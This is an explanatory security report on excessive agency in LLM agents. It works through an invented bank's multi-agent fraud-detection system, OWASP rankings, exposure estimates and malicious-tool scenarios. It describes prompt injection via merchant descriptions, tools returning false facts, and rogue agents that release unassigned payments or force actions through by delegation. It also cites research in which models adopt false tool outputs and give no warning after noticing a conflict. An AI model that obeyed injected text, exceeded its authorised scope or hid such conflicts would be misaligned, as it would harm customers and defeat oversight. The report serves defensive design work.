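# Excessive agency in autonomous agents: limiting what malicious tools and rogue agents can do in multi-agent fraud detection

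## What excessive agency is and how a multi-agent fraud detection system works

Excessive agency is a security weakness in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A system has this weakness when it can take damaging actions because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, ranked it third among the risks of LLM applications. The weakness matters much more in a system that can move money than in a chatbot that can only return text.

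Fraud detection is a useful case because banks have reasons to give agents that power. Suspicious payments arrive at all hours, delays annoy genuine customers, and a wrong release can be hard to reverse. The example throughout is an invented bank, where an orchestrator and four agents investigate suspicious payments and then hold or release them. All figures for the bank are also invented.

### Agents, tools and prompt injection

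A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look up an account or stop a transfer. An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can plan, call tools, read the results and continue. A *tool* is a function or service that an agent can call to read data or to act. OWASP also calls tools "extensions", and some vendors call them "plugins" or "skills".

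The loop starts when the software gives the model an instruction, a list of the available tools and a description of each. The model writes a next step, such as a request for the last ninety days of transactions on an account. The software detects the request, runs the query with its own credentials and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another step based on that longer input. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the software reaches its limit on steps. Engineers describe this cycle as planning, acting and observing. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the same cycle as repeated calls to a model, with the output of earlier calls directing later ones.

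The credentials belong to the software around the model, so what an agent can do depends on its tools and the accounts behind them. A developer can change both without changing the model. The loop also creates a risk, because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model uses to decide its next step.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, so developers no longer have to write a separate connection for each service. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and an input format. The agent's software fetches this list and passes it to the model. A bank can add a supplier's tool by pointing its agents at the supplier's server, but doing so also puts text written by the supplier, such as the tool's description, into the model's input.

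That opens the way to *prompt injection*, in which text that reaches a model as input changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that trains security testers, explains that the problem persists because language models do not separate commands from data. A web developer can stop an attacker from inserting commands into a database query by using a parameterised query, which keeps the two apart. But a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, retrieved documents and tool replies as a single stream, with no reliable mark to distinguish instructions from evidence. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software-security firm, that every countermeasure therefore lowers the probability of a successful injection without bringing it to zero.

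An attacker can type the injected text directly. In *indirect* injection, the attacker leaves it somewhere the agent will later read, such as a web page, an image or a tool's response. HackerDNA notes that invisible Unicode characters can hide the text from a human reviewer. At the example bank, a fraudster who registers a shop could write in its public description that the merchant has already passed all fraud checks and that reviewers should approve its payments. If the investigation agent reads this and recommends release, the fraudster has used the bank's authority through the agent. Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*, meaning a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks it.

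### OWASP's definition and the three root causes

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model, whatever made the model malfunction. The triggers OWASP counts include facts that a model invents in answer to a harmless but badly written prompt, and injected instructions. Those instructions may come from a user, from the results of a *malicious tool* (one that an attacker built, altered or took over) or, in a system with several agents, from a compromised agent. The vulnerability lies in what the system can do after any of these triggers, so a better model makes some triggers rarer but does not remove the vulnerability. A bank can therefore have excessive agency for years without an incident.

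OWASP also distinguishes excessive agency from insecure output handling, which is the failure to check a model's output carefully enough before another program uses it. OWASP lists three root causes of excessive agency, and any one of them is enough to produce it.

*Excessive functionality* means the agent can reach tools or functions its task does not need. The bank's investigation agent has to read a merchant's registration details, but the supplier's merchant-lookup tool can also send messages to merchants, and nobody at the bank has switched this off. An injected instruction could make the agent use that function to send a customer's transaction history to the fraudster. OWASP's less obvious examples are a plugin that developers tried out and abandoned but left within the agent's reach, and a tool meant to run one specific shell command but able to run any.

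*Excessive permissions* means that a tool or agent has more access to other systems than its task requires. The bank's retrieval agent only reads records, but its tool connects to the customer database through an account that can also update and delete them. This differs from excessive functionality, which concerns what the agent can ask the tool to do rather than what the database lets the tool do. Even if the retrieval tool has no delete function, a flaw in it could turn a read into a deletion. OWASP's other example is a tool that serves one user at a time but logs in with a privileged account that can open every user's files.

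*Excessive autonomy* means that high-impact actions run without independent verification or approval. The bank's action agent has a function and permissions that fit its job, which is to release payments. Its autonomy is excessive because it releases a payment of any size as soon as it receives a recommendation to do so, and nothing outside the agents checks the release.

The three often occur together. In OWASP's example, an assistant summarises a person's incoming email through a plugin that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A read-only plugin, a login limited to reading, or a requirement that a person press "send" on each draft would have prevented the forwarding.

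According to OWASP, excessive agency can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, depending on which systems the application can reach. At the bank, account records could leak, a fraudulent transfer could go through, or the action agent could hold every salary payment in the queue. An ordinary model error is enough to cause the last of these.

Whether an agent has "more than its task needs" depends on how precisely the task is described. A messaging function looks useful if the investigation agent's job is to "deal with suspicious merchants", but it is unnecessary if the job is to report whether a merchant's registration fits the payment. Vague job descriptions are therefore a source of excessive agency. The size of the problem depends separately on *exposure*, the largest loss a misused power can cause before someone stops it.

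### The entry's place in OWASP's lists

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so changes in an entry's number reflect changes in concern about that risk. Excessive agency was LLM08 in the 2023/24 list, as the software company Timeplus notes in its slides on a later edition. It became LLM06 in the 2025 list and LLM03 in the list OWASP released in August 2026, where only prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information rank higher. Its rise of three places was the second largest that year, after unbounded consumption, OWASP's name for runaway use of computing resources, which rose four.

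Earlier editions of the OWASP list were based on practitioners' votes. In this edition, the vote carries 75% of the weight and incident data the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project's leaders limited the data to a quarter because they thought one noisy year should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the team collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to read them. Only the 6,639 records (about 86%) with enough detail to sort could influence the ranking. OWASP's own announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands" of real incidents and gives no weights. The exact figures come from the project's leaders and from trade publications that describe the 2026 document, and these accounts agree.

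The expert vote and the data agreed on excessive agency. Help Net Security reports that both place the damage in deployments of agents. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents and so has a commercial interest, goes further and calls this the risk on which experts and the record agree most clearly. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a penetration-testing firm's comparison of the editions, complicates that claim. It reports that OWASP has the highest confidence in the entry on sensitive information, where the vote and the data fully agree.

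Prompt injection shows how much the incident record can miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but it means that both low and high counts can be grounds for concern. Public vulnerability databases also mostly hold flaws in released software, so a loss inside a bank's private system may never appear in them. Excessive agency's third place is decent evidence that practitioners' concern matches the public record, but it doesn't show how often banks lose money this way.

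The entry's content has changed less than its rank. Infosecurity Magazine describes the 2026 entry with the same definition and three root causes as in 2025, and Citadelo finds that the recommended countermeasures "did not change much", even though the whole document grew from 46 pages to 122. The changes are mostly to the entry's context. It now refers readers to OWASP's separate list for agents when the model acts on its own, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by Invicti, a security testing vendor.

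The 2026 document also places the ten risks in three concentric layers, according to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a Swiss security site. Prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoned data form the outer layer, where attacks enter. Leaked data, excess consumption and misinformation are at the centre, as the final harms. Excessive agency is in the middle layer, among the weaknesses that transmit and amplify an attack. This fits the definition well, because the same injected sentence can be a nuisance in one system and cause a lost payment in another, depending on what the agent can reach.

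The rise is largely due to what organisations now build. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most early LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools, whereas by 2026 agents with memory, file access and multi-step tasks had become normal. The project's leaders, quoted by Help Net Security, tell developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to assume that the model will fail and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when it does.

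Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs enough agency to repair itself, so cutting agency for safety may leave an organisation with a less capable and less secure system. He adds that nobody can inspect and approve an agent's behaviour beforehand because it forms anew at each run, and he would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login and authorisation software, disagrees in the same article. He argues that nobody can guarantee a model will resist deception, but permissions determine what a deceived model may do, and they can be fixed and predictable even though the model is not.

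Hayes has the stronger case for payments. Feedback on a fraudulent transfer tends to arrive after the money has gone, and learning from the loss does not recover it. Maccherone's approach suits mistakes that the bank can undo, such as a risk score that later evidence corrects. His objection is also a fair warning against removing powers that the task needs, since a fraud system that cannot stop any fraud is safe only in the sense that it does no damage itself.

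### Tool misuse, rogue agents and least agency

OWASP published its separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. The project's leaders told Help Net Security that the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application. Once the model has tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences, the risk belongs on the agentic list. A fraud detection system that can release payments falls under both, and Invicti advises anyone near that boundary to use the two lists together.

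OWASP's agentic list has no entry for excessive agency, but tool misuse (ASI02) and rogue agents (ASI10) come close. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's post introducing the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describes tool misuse as agents using legitimate tools for destructive ends, and cites an incident involving Amazon's coding assistant Q. It includes misalignment, concealment and self-directed action under rogue agents, and cites the "meltdown" of an agent on the coding platform Replit. A broader definition suits a bank, which has to contain an agent's behaviour before it knows the cause. In this sense, a *rogue agent* is any agent that acts outside its authorised scope, whether or not an attacker caused it.

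The example bank's action agent shows how excessive agency, tool misuse and going rogue differ. The agent can release payments of any size with no outside check. This is excessive agency, a property of the design that exists even when nothing goes wrong. If a false merchant record leads the agent to release a fraudulent payment from a case that the orchestrator properly assigned to it, that is tool misuse, because the agent used a tool it was meant to have but caused harm. If the agent starts releasing payments from cases that nobody assigned to it, perhaps because it puts an instruction to keep the queue short above its other instructions, it has gone rogue. Excessive agency means the bank can lose more money in either event. Removing it would not prevent every misuse or rogue act, since even a well-limited agent can apply a necessary power to the wrong payment.

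The traditional way to limit excess authority is *least privilege*, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. This rule would remove the retrieval agent's power to delete records, but it works less well against an agent that has the right permissions and uses them hundreds of times an hour without supervision. OWASP extends the rule to autonomy under the name *least agency*, which gives an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task needs. A bank applying least privilege asks whether the action agent should be able to release payments at all. To apply least agency, it also asks which payments the agent can release, how many, and on whose instructions.

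Neither rule is very effective as an instruction to the model, because injected text can give the model conflicting instructions. OWASP therefore calls for *complete mediation*, which means checking every request to a protected system against policy. A *policy monitor* is software outside the model that makes these checks and allows or refuses each proposed action.

### The example bank

The bank's layout follows a published architecture for Oracle's cloud service, OCI. Oracle's *Learn About Deploying a Multi-Agent AI Fraud Detection System on OCI* proposes this architecture and credits the insurer Guardian Life's fraud prevention work as its inspiration. The process starts when monitoring software detects an anomalous transaction or an analyst asks a question. An orchestrator splits the work into subtasks, gives them to specialised agents and merges the results. A data retrieval agent fetches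 recent transactions, account profiles and claims history through predefined tools that each run a fixed database query. A fraud analyzer agent then assesses this data.

Oracle plans the analyzer in two phases. In the first phase, the analyzer can be a set of rules or an anomaly detection model that returns a score and perhaps an explanation. In the second, a language model adds a written account of the case, for example that a customer's recent purchases abroad are five standard deviations from the usual pattern. The results go to human investigators and to alert systems such as mail servers. Oracle also allows for other agents, such as one that would consult outside services like sanctions lists or credit bureaus.

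Suppose a customer's account at the invented bank sends €6,400 to an online electronics shop the customer has never used. The monitoring software flags the payment, which waits while the agents work. The orchestrator opens a case and begins to delegate. *Delegation* means that one agent hands another a task and some authority to carry it out.

The retrieval agent fetches the customer's profile and the last ninety days of transactions. The scoring agent compares the payment with that history and rates its risk at 71 out of 100, mainly because of the amount and the new payee. The investigation agent then calls the merchant-lookup tool, which an outside company runs and the bank reaches through MCP. The tool returns the shop's registration date, its address, the number of complaints and a free-text description. The agent writes a short finding that the shop has traded for six years, few customers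 have complained, and the purchase fits the customer's recent spending on a new home. It recommends releasing the payment. The orchestrator passes the finding to the action agent, which instructs the payment system to release the money. If the finding had been unfavourable, the action agent would have placed the payment on hold for the bank's fraud team.

| Component | Task | What it calls | What it produces |
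|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Opens the case and assigns the work | The four agents | Instructions, together with earlier results |
| Retrieval agent | Fetches records | The bank's customer and transaction databases | Account history |
| Scoring agent | Rates the risk | The bank's anomaly detection model | A score from 0 to 100, with reasons |
| Investigation agent | Examines the merchant | The third-party merchant-lookup tool | A written finding and a recommendation |
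| Action agent | Carries out the outcome | The payment system | A hold or a release |

The bank's design differs from Oracle's in several ways, most of which add risk. The bank splits Oracle's single analyzer into two agents, one for scoring and one for investigation, which adds another handover where an error can pass from one agent to the next. Every case also passes through the outside service, which is only a possible addition in Oracle's design.

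Oracle also uses one server both to coordinate the agents and to connect them to the databases through MCP. At the bank, the orchestrator is a language-model agent like the others, and the tools sit behind separate MCP servers. In Oracle's first phase, the retrieval agent runs its queries without any AI decision-making, which is safer because a fixed query cannot follow an instruction hidden in a record. The bank's retrieval agent uses a language model so that it can choose which records a case needs.

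The action agent is the largest departure from Oracle's design. Oracle's process ends with reports and alerts to people, and none of the agents it describes holds or releases payments. A manipulated analysis in that design could still mislead an investigator or expose customer data, but a person would have to act on it before it affected a payment. The bank has removed that person from routine cases to act within minutes, so a false sentence in a merchant's record can lead to a completed transfer.

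## Listing what each agent and tool can do, and estimating the damage

The bank's engineers need a full list of what each agent and tool can do before the bank can restrict any of it. Design documents are a poor source for this list because they describe each component's intended job and rarely mention what else it could do. A diagram of the bank's system would show that the merchant-lookup tool returns merchant records, but probably not that it can also send messages.

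### Drawing up the inventory

The engineers therefore work from the running system. They fetch the current list of tools from each MCP server and find the account each tool logs in with. They then look up that account's rights on the system behind the tool, because those rights limit what the tool can do if it fails or someone subverts it. For each action that changes something, they ask the team in charge of the target system whether it can reverse the action and how long that would take.

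The table below uses invented entries and lists agents and tools in separate rows. The bank's four specialist agents have no credentials of their own, so each agent's row records the text it handles and the tools it can call. Each tool's row records what those calls can reach.

| Component | Can read | Can write | Can trigger | Credentials | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Case files and every agent's results | Case files | All four agents | Its own account on the case system | Edits to files, yes, from the version history |
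| Retrieval agent | Instructions and query results | Account summaries | Database query tool | The tool's | Yes, until another agent acts on the summary |
| Database query tool | Customer and transaction records | The same records, including deletions | Nothing | A database account shared with the reporting team | Deletions, from the nightly backup; leaks, no |
| Scoring agent | Account history | A score with reasons | Anomaly detection service | The service's | Yes, until another agent acts on the score |
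| Anomaly detection service | Transactions | Scores, model settings and the alert threshold | Nothing | An administrator account | Settings, yes; payments missed in the meantime, no |
| Investigation agent | Account history, score and merchant record | A finding and a recommendation | Merchant-lookup tool | The tool's | Yes, until another agent acts on the finding |
| Merchant-lookup tool | Whatever the agent sends it | Text that enters the agent's input | Messages to merchants and any program on the supplier's servers | The bank's subscription key and the supplier's own accounts | No |
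| Action agent | The finding and the orchestrator's instructions | The outcome of the case | Payment tool | The tool's | Depends on the payment tool |
| Payment tool | The queue of waiting payments | Payment status | Holds and releases of any size | A payment operations account | Holds, yes; releases, only if the receiving bank returns the money |

The credentials column shows problems that a list of functions would miss. The anomaly detection service only needs to return scores, but it logs in as an administrator, so it can also change the threshold at which the monitoring software flags a payment. The query tool shares its database account with the reporting team, which makes misuse harder to trace. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a catalogue of threats written for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of twenty agents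 that log in to a database with one password. If one of them runs a suspicious query on salary data, the log shows only the shared login, so nobody can tell which agent ran it.

An inventory also goes out of date quickly. Oracle presents the ability to add agents or tools by updating a configuration file as an advantage of its design. The bank can add them the same way, so its engineers need to repeat the exercise whenever the configuration changes. A supplier can also make the inventory outdated by adding a function to its own server, which requires no change at the bank.

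### Powers reached through another agent or a tool's code

The action agent follows the investigation agent's recommendations, so the supplier of the merchant-lookup tool can cause a payment to be released, even though the tool's row in the table does not mention payments.

To find powers like this, the engineers start from a damaging action and work backwards. The payment tool releases money when the action agent calls it. The action agent acts on what the orchestrator passes on, the orchestrator relies on the investigation agent, and the investigation agent relies on the merchant-lookup tool, which returns a description that the merchant wrote. There are five handovers between the merchant's text and the money, and none has an independent check. The engineers stop when they reach text from outside the bank, and they add "can cause a release" to the row for each agent and tool along the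 way.

Indirect access to data is just as easy to overlook. In Oracle's design, the orchestration server turns an agent's request for customer information into a database query and returns the result. An inventory of only direct connections would list the fraud analyzer as having no database access, even though it can get customer records through the server.

Agents can also pick up permissions through delegation. Nguyen and colleagues describe a supervising agent that holds database administrator rights so that it can assign work, and worker agents that keep those rights after receiving a task. They also describe attackers who read audit logs to learn which agents call payment tools, then take over a weaker agent and send requests through it. To test for inherited rights, the bank can have the orchestrator assign a harmless task, then check whether the receiving agent can now do anything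 its own row does not list.

A tool's code can also do things its description doesn't mention, especially when it runs on someone else's computers. The bank sees the merchant-lookup function's name and description, but the supplier decides what happens to the request. When filling in the inventory, the bank should therefore assume that the supplier can keep or forward everything the investigation agent sends. If the agent includes a customer's name and recent purchases to get a better match, those details belong in the "can read" column even if the tool doesn't need them.

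### Sorting the harms

The inventory leads to five main harms at the bank, which differ in how fast they grow and how much the bank can repair.

The most obvious harm is releasing fraudulent payments, because the money leaves at once and comes back only if another institution cooperates. The same tool can also freeze honest customers' payments. An employee can lift a hold in seconds, but its consequences may be harder to reverse. A customer whose rent arrives two days late may owe a penalty, and a small firm may miss its payroll.

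Reviewing the bank's agents one at a time would miss that two of them together can leak customer records. The retrieval agent can read the records but has no tool that sends data outside the bank. The orchestrator passes the retrieval agent's results to the investigation agent, which cannot query the database but can send data outside. An account history can therefore reach the merchant-lookup supplier or, through the supplier's messaging function, a merchant.

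Altering case files causes less immediate loss, but it can lead to wrong decisions later. If the orchestrator adds a false note that a customer confirmed a payment by telephone, the fraud team may close the case and refuse the customer's claim. The team can restore the original text from the version history, but only if someone suspects that the note is false.

Changing an alert threshold affects more payments than any other action on the list. With a higher threshold, the monitoring software flags fewer payments, and the rest go through without a case. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar weakness in shared configuration files, where raising the refund amount that requires a manager's approval from $500 to $50,000 would affect every agent that uses the file. One such change can do more damage than hundreds of wrong releases, and it produces no unusual activity in the payment tool.

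### Estimating exposure

For a power that an agent can use repeatedly, the bank can estimate its exposure (the largest loss before someone steps in) with a simple product:

exposure = calls per hour × value per call × hours until stopped

The number of calls per hour should be the highest rate the tool accepts, since a faulty or manipulated agent may exceed its usual rate. Value per call is the money at stake in each call. The hours run from the first bad call until the tool stops accepting calls, so they include the time staff need to notice the problem, agree on what is happening and cut off access.

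Suppose the bank's payment tool accepts 600 releases an hour, the average payment is $900, and staff need four hours to stop the agent. The exposure is 600 × $900 × 4, or $2.16 million. If the agent wrongly holds payments at the same rate, it affects 600 × 4, or 2,400 payments. Their total value is the amount of money delayed, rather than lost.

The $2.16 million assumes that every released payment is fraudulent. On an ordinary day most flagged payments may come from honest customers, and if only one in twenty were fraudulent, the loss would be $108,000. But an attacker who discovers that the agent is releasing everything can fill the queue with fraudulent payments, so the bank should plan for the full $2.16 million. That figure is useful for comparing powers, but it isn't a ceiling, because the payment tool has no limit on payment size. If the attacker's payments averaged $6,000, four hours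 would cost $14.4 million.

The engineers should check the rate just as carefully. Nguyen and colleagues note that some systems automatically start more copies of an agent when demand rises, and each copy can have its own quota of tool calls. A second copy of the action agent would allow 1,200 releases an hour and double the exposure to $4.32 million. Nguyen and colleagues also describe retries that repeat a financial transaction because the system cannot tell whether the first attempt succeeded. The engineers should measure the rate at the payment system, where calls from every copy arrive, and include the retries.

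Halving any of the three numbers halves the result. Caps can lower the rate and the value, and faster detection shortens the time.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the gross loss, which ignores recovered money. If other banks returned 30% of the payments in the base case, the net loss would be about $1.51 million. The net loss is useful for a financial forecast but a poor basis for setting limits, because recovery depends on how quickly the fraudsters move the money on.

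Leaked data has no obvious value per call, so the bank can count the customers exposed instead. If the query tool accepts 1,000 requests an hour and each returns one customer's records, four hours of misuse expose up to 4,000 customers. Stopping the tool prevents further leaks but doesn't retrieve data already leaked, so the final term of the formula understates how long the harm lasts.

The formula fails in another way when an agent changes a threshold, because that may take only one call. The bank should instead multiply the number of payments that escape review each hour by the hours until someone restores the setting. For altered case files, it can count the cases that staff would have to reopen.

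Lost trust is the hardest harm to estimate. Some of the customers behind the 2,400 held payments will close their accounts, and others will ignore the bank's next genuine fraud warning. Any dollar figure would be mostly guesswork, so it is better to record the number of customers affected next to the dollar exposure. This keeps a harm with a low direct cost from dropping to the bottom of the list.

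### Checking the inventory against published threat lists

Engineers who built a system tend to list the failures they already had in mind. Published threat lists help them find others, and OWASP's agentic list is a good place to start because it is short and covers more than tool misuse and rogue agents. Its entry on identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) is a reason to recheck the credentials column, and its entry on the supply chain (ASI04) applies directly to the merchant-lookup tool.

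OWASP also publishes a longer guide, the Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide, which uses a method called MAESTRO to divide a system into layers and look for threats in each. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared the guide with research on multi-agent security and proposed adding 17 threats. They judged that the guide misses ten of these entirely and covers seven in part.

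Several of the additions would change the bank's inventory. *Unsafe delegation escalation* occurs when an agent gains rights that nobody meant to give it, such as when a agent meant only to verify results starts carrying out tasks. *Delegation pressure* occurs when a planning agent forces an action through despite another agent's objections. The bank's orchestrator could do this by telling the action agent to release a payment after an unfavourable finding, so the orchestrator's row should also list the power to release payments. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also include attacks that split a task among agents so that each agent's actions look acceptable, as happened in the bank's leak of customer records.

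The proposal deliberately includes threats because they are possible, without waiting for incidents. It is therefore a good source of questions for an inventory but a weak guide to which threats are likely.

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against a common list of multi-agent threats. To build the list, they wrote a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters, then used generative AI to look for threats in each part. They prompted the model to explain why each threat differed from those facing a single AI model. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories, and they scored each framework on a three-point scale for every threat.

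OWASP's agentic security material had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and also led for the design phase. A generative AI toolkit from the US Department of Defense's digital and AI office led for development and operation. Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest categories were non-determinism (where the same input can lead to different behaviour), with a mean score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Both were below 2, which Nguyen and colleagues had set as the lowest average they would expect. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

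They also report that no framework covers the majority of any category, which seems to contradict OWASP's 65.3%. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 (no coverage) to 3 (full coverage) and the percentage is the score divided by 3. A framework that covered nothing would then still get 33%, and OWASP's mean score would be about 1.96, slightly less than halfway from no coverage to full coverage. The 65.3% would therefore not mean that the list covers two-thirds of a bank's risks.

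The method is another reason for caution. A language model drafted the threats, one professional did the first expert review, and the literature survey for each threat was unfinished when the results were published. The scores also measure how well a framework matches this list of threats, so they cannot show whether a company that follows the framework suffers fewer losses. Some of OWASP's gaps, such as attacks on graphics processors, matter little to a bank that rents its language model from a supplier.

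The comparison is more useful for choosing lists than for grading them. Besides OWASP's material, the bank would benefit from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques with real cases, which Nguyen and colleagues found strongest on prompt injection, poisoned data sources and the supply chain. The US Government Accountability Office's framework got the middle score on all 79 threat groups where it received credit, because it gives auditors questions to ask but no technical controls. It could help the bank decide who is responsible for each row of the inventory, but not determine what a tool can reach. The low score for data leakage gives the engineers a reason to trace leaks themselves, whichever lists they use.

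### Threats specific to finance

General lists cover little of how money moves. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), reviewed research, technical standards and incidents involving agents that trade or make payments. They describe 12 routes by which a failure in one part of a system causes harm in another, and they consider four the most immediate because each turns outside text, a tool or a software component into an authorised transaction.

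Two of the four attacks are directly relevant to the inventory. In a *tool-to-reasoning* attack, a tool supplies false data that leads the agent to a bad decision, as when the merchant-lookup tool describes a fraudulent shop as reliable. In a *tool-to-transaction* attack, the agent decides correctly, but the tool then changes the transaction. The bank's table lists the payment tool as able to hold and release payments. The engineers should also check whether its code can alter the amount or the recipient, because if it can, the customer would not be protected even if every agent decided correctly.

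Mao and colleagues focus on blockchains and payments made through APIs, and they exclude traditional payment systems. Their emphasis on irreversible transactions therefore applies only partly to a bank, which can sometimes recall a transfer. They also call two of the 12 routes speculative because there is little evidence for them.

Their warning about slow losses applies better here. In the incidents and scenarios they examined, the most damaging campaigns were often a long series of small manipulations, each plausible on its own. They give the example of splitting payments to stay under a reporting threshold. In the United States, money services businesses must report cash transactions above $10,000.

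The exposure formula can represent such a loss if the bank uses a low rate and a long duration. Suppose a slightly false merchant record leads the action agent to release two fraudulent payments an hour, again at $900 each, and nobody notices for 50 days. Over those 1,200 hours, the loss is 2 × $900 × 1,200, or $2.16 million, the same as in the four-hour base case. An alarm set to detect 600 releases an hour would never go off. The bank should therefore calculate the payment tool's exposure twice, once for a burst at the maximum rate and once for a small error that lasts until the next thorough review.

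## How a malicious tool causes harm

An attacker who controls the merchant-lookup tool could be its supplier, an employee of the supplier or someone who has broken into the supplier's server. The tool can then cause harm in four ways: its code can misuse the data it receives, its replies can contain false facts, its text can carry instructions that the model follows, or it can work properly until the bank approves it and then change. Only planted instructions require the model to mistake data for a command, so a model that never made that mistake would still leave the bank exposed to the other three.

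### Misusing data and credentials

Suppose that, when checking the €6,400 payment, the investigation agent sends the lookup tool the customer's name and recent purchases along with the shop's name. The supplier's server returns the right record but also saves the request for the attacker, who can now phone the customer and pose convincingly as the bank. The agents still reach the correct decision about the payment. The theft doesn't show in the model's behaviour, because ordinary code carries it out after the model has made its request.

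A tool can take more when its code runs on the bank's computers. Developers often install an MCP server as a downloaded package, and its code can then use any files, passwords and network connections that its account can reach. The damage may start before a model first calls the tool. In June 2026, OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed a package that impersonated the official MCP server for Postgres databases. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), the package ran a script as soon as someone installed it and sent out details of the computer, including its name.

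The root cause is excessive permissions. The investigation agent doesn't need a full account history to check a shop's registration, and an installed tool rarely needs all the permissions of the account that runs it. The bank's log of tool calls would show the request and a correct reply, but not the copy of the data on the supplier's server. If the tool ran at the bank, engineers could look for connections to unfamiliar addresses, but they would find none if the attacker used the same server for genuine lookups and stolen data.

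Requiring a person to approve every payment release would not prevent the theft, because the data leaves before anyone decides on the payment. A prompt injection scanner would find nothing either, because the reply contains no instructions. The bank can protect the customer by sending only the shop's name, but the supplier would still learn which merchants the bank is investigating and could warn them.

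### Returning false facts

Now suppose the shop is three weeks old and already has forty complaints, but the tool returns a record showing six years of trading and almost no complaints. The investigation agent reads the record accurately and recommends release. The orchestrator passes on the finding, and the action agent sends €6,400 to the fraudster, even though every agent worked as intended.

The tool did not need any power over payments or records to cause harm. A read-only tool can still be unsafe, because "read-only" describes only what the tool can change directly. At the bank, the tool's answer helps determine whether money goes out, so a false answer can cost as much as a misused payment function.

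*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes judgment manipulation, in which false data influences an agent's decision, from prompt injection. An agent has to read data to make a decision, so judgment manipulation can work even if the agent never mistakes the data for a command.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents accept false answers from their tools. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. They replaced correct content in the tools' outputs with plausible errors, without adding any instructions. On average, the agents repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, still repeated false search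 content in about half of cases.

Some of this trust is reasonable, since developers provide tools to supply facts that a model lacks. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions the models had answered correctly without a tool. False search results still replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a corrupted search. The bank's agents have less knowledge to check a tool's output against, because a model probably knows nothing about a small online shop. Consistent with this, the agents in the study accepted false content more often when it concerned fast-changing facts or papers published after the models' training.

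When the agents adopted false content from search or calculations, only 4.2% of their final answers warned the user. Two Qwen models noted in their reasoning that there was a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of the runs where they adopted a false calculation, yet still gave the false result. The bank's investigation agent could therefore sound confident in its finding even if its reasoning contained a clear warning.

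A false record can mislead a model without being persuasively written. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to judge factual claims from ten retrieved passages. Without false passages, 7.9% of the models' verdicts were wrong. One false passage in ten raised this to 40.2%, and five raised it to 57.9%. False passages in a neutral news style misled the models more often (54.8%) than formal text with citations (42.4%) or informal rumours (36.9%). Merchant records consist of plain dates and numbers, which is close to the style that misled the models most often.

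False data can also hurt honest merchants. Zhan and colleagues found that models rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious (14.5% against 6.8%). A malicious tool could use cautious wording to get a competitor's payments held. In another experiment, they planted fake references that led agents in circles, and GPT-4o entered these loops in 94.6% of runs. At the bank, company records that refer to one another in a loop could use up the investigation agent's steps and delay the case.

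Neither group tested payments, so their percentages can't be used to predict the bank's losses. Their results suggest, however, that telling the agent to be careful would help only a little. Yang and colleagues prompted six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, which reduced the adoption of false search answers only from 75.4% to 70.0%. A second call is also a poor check when the attacker controls both replies.

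Excessive autonomy turns the false record into a loss because the action agent releases the money without independent verification. The logs would contain a valid request, a well-formed reply, a sensible finding and an authorised release. The bank would discover the error only if it compared the record with another source, such as a company register, or if the customer complained. Narrower permissions and fewer functions would not help, because the tool is performing only its required function. An approval step may also fail if the employee sees only the same false record. A cap on payment size would limit each loss but still allow small fraudulent payments.

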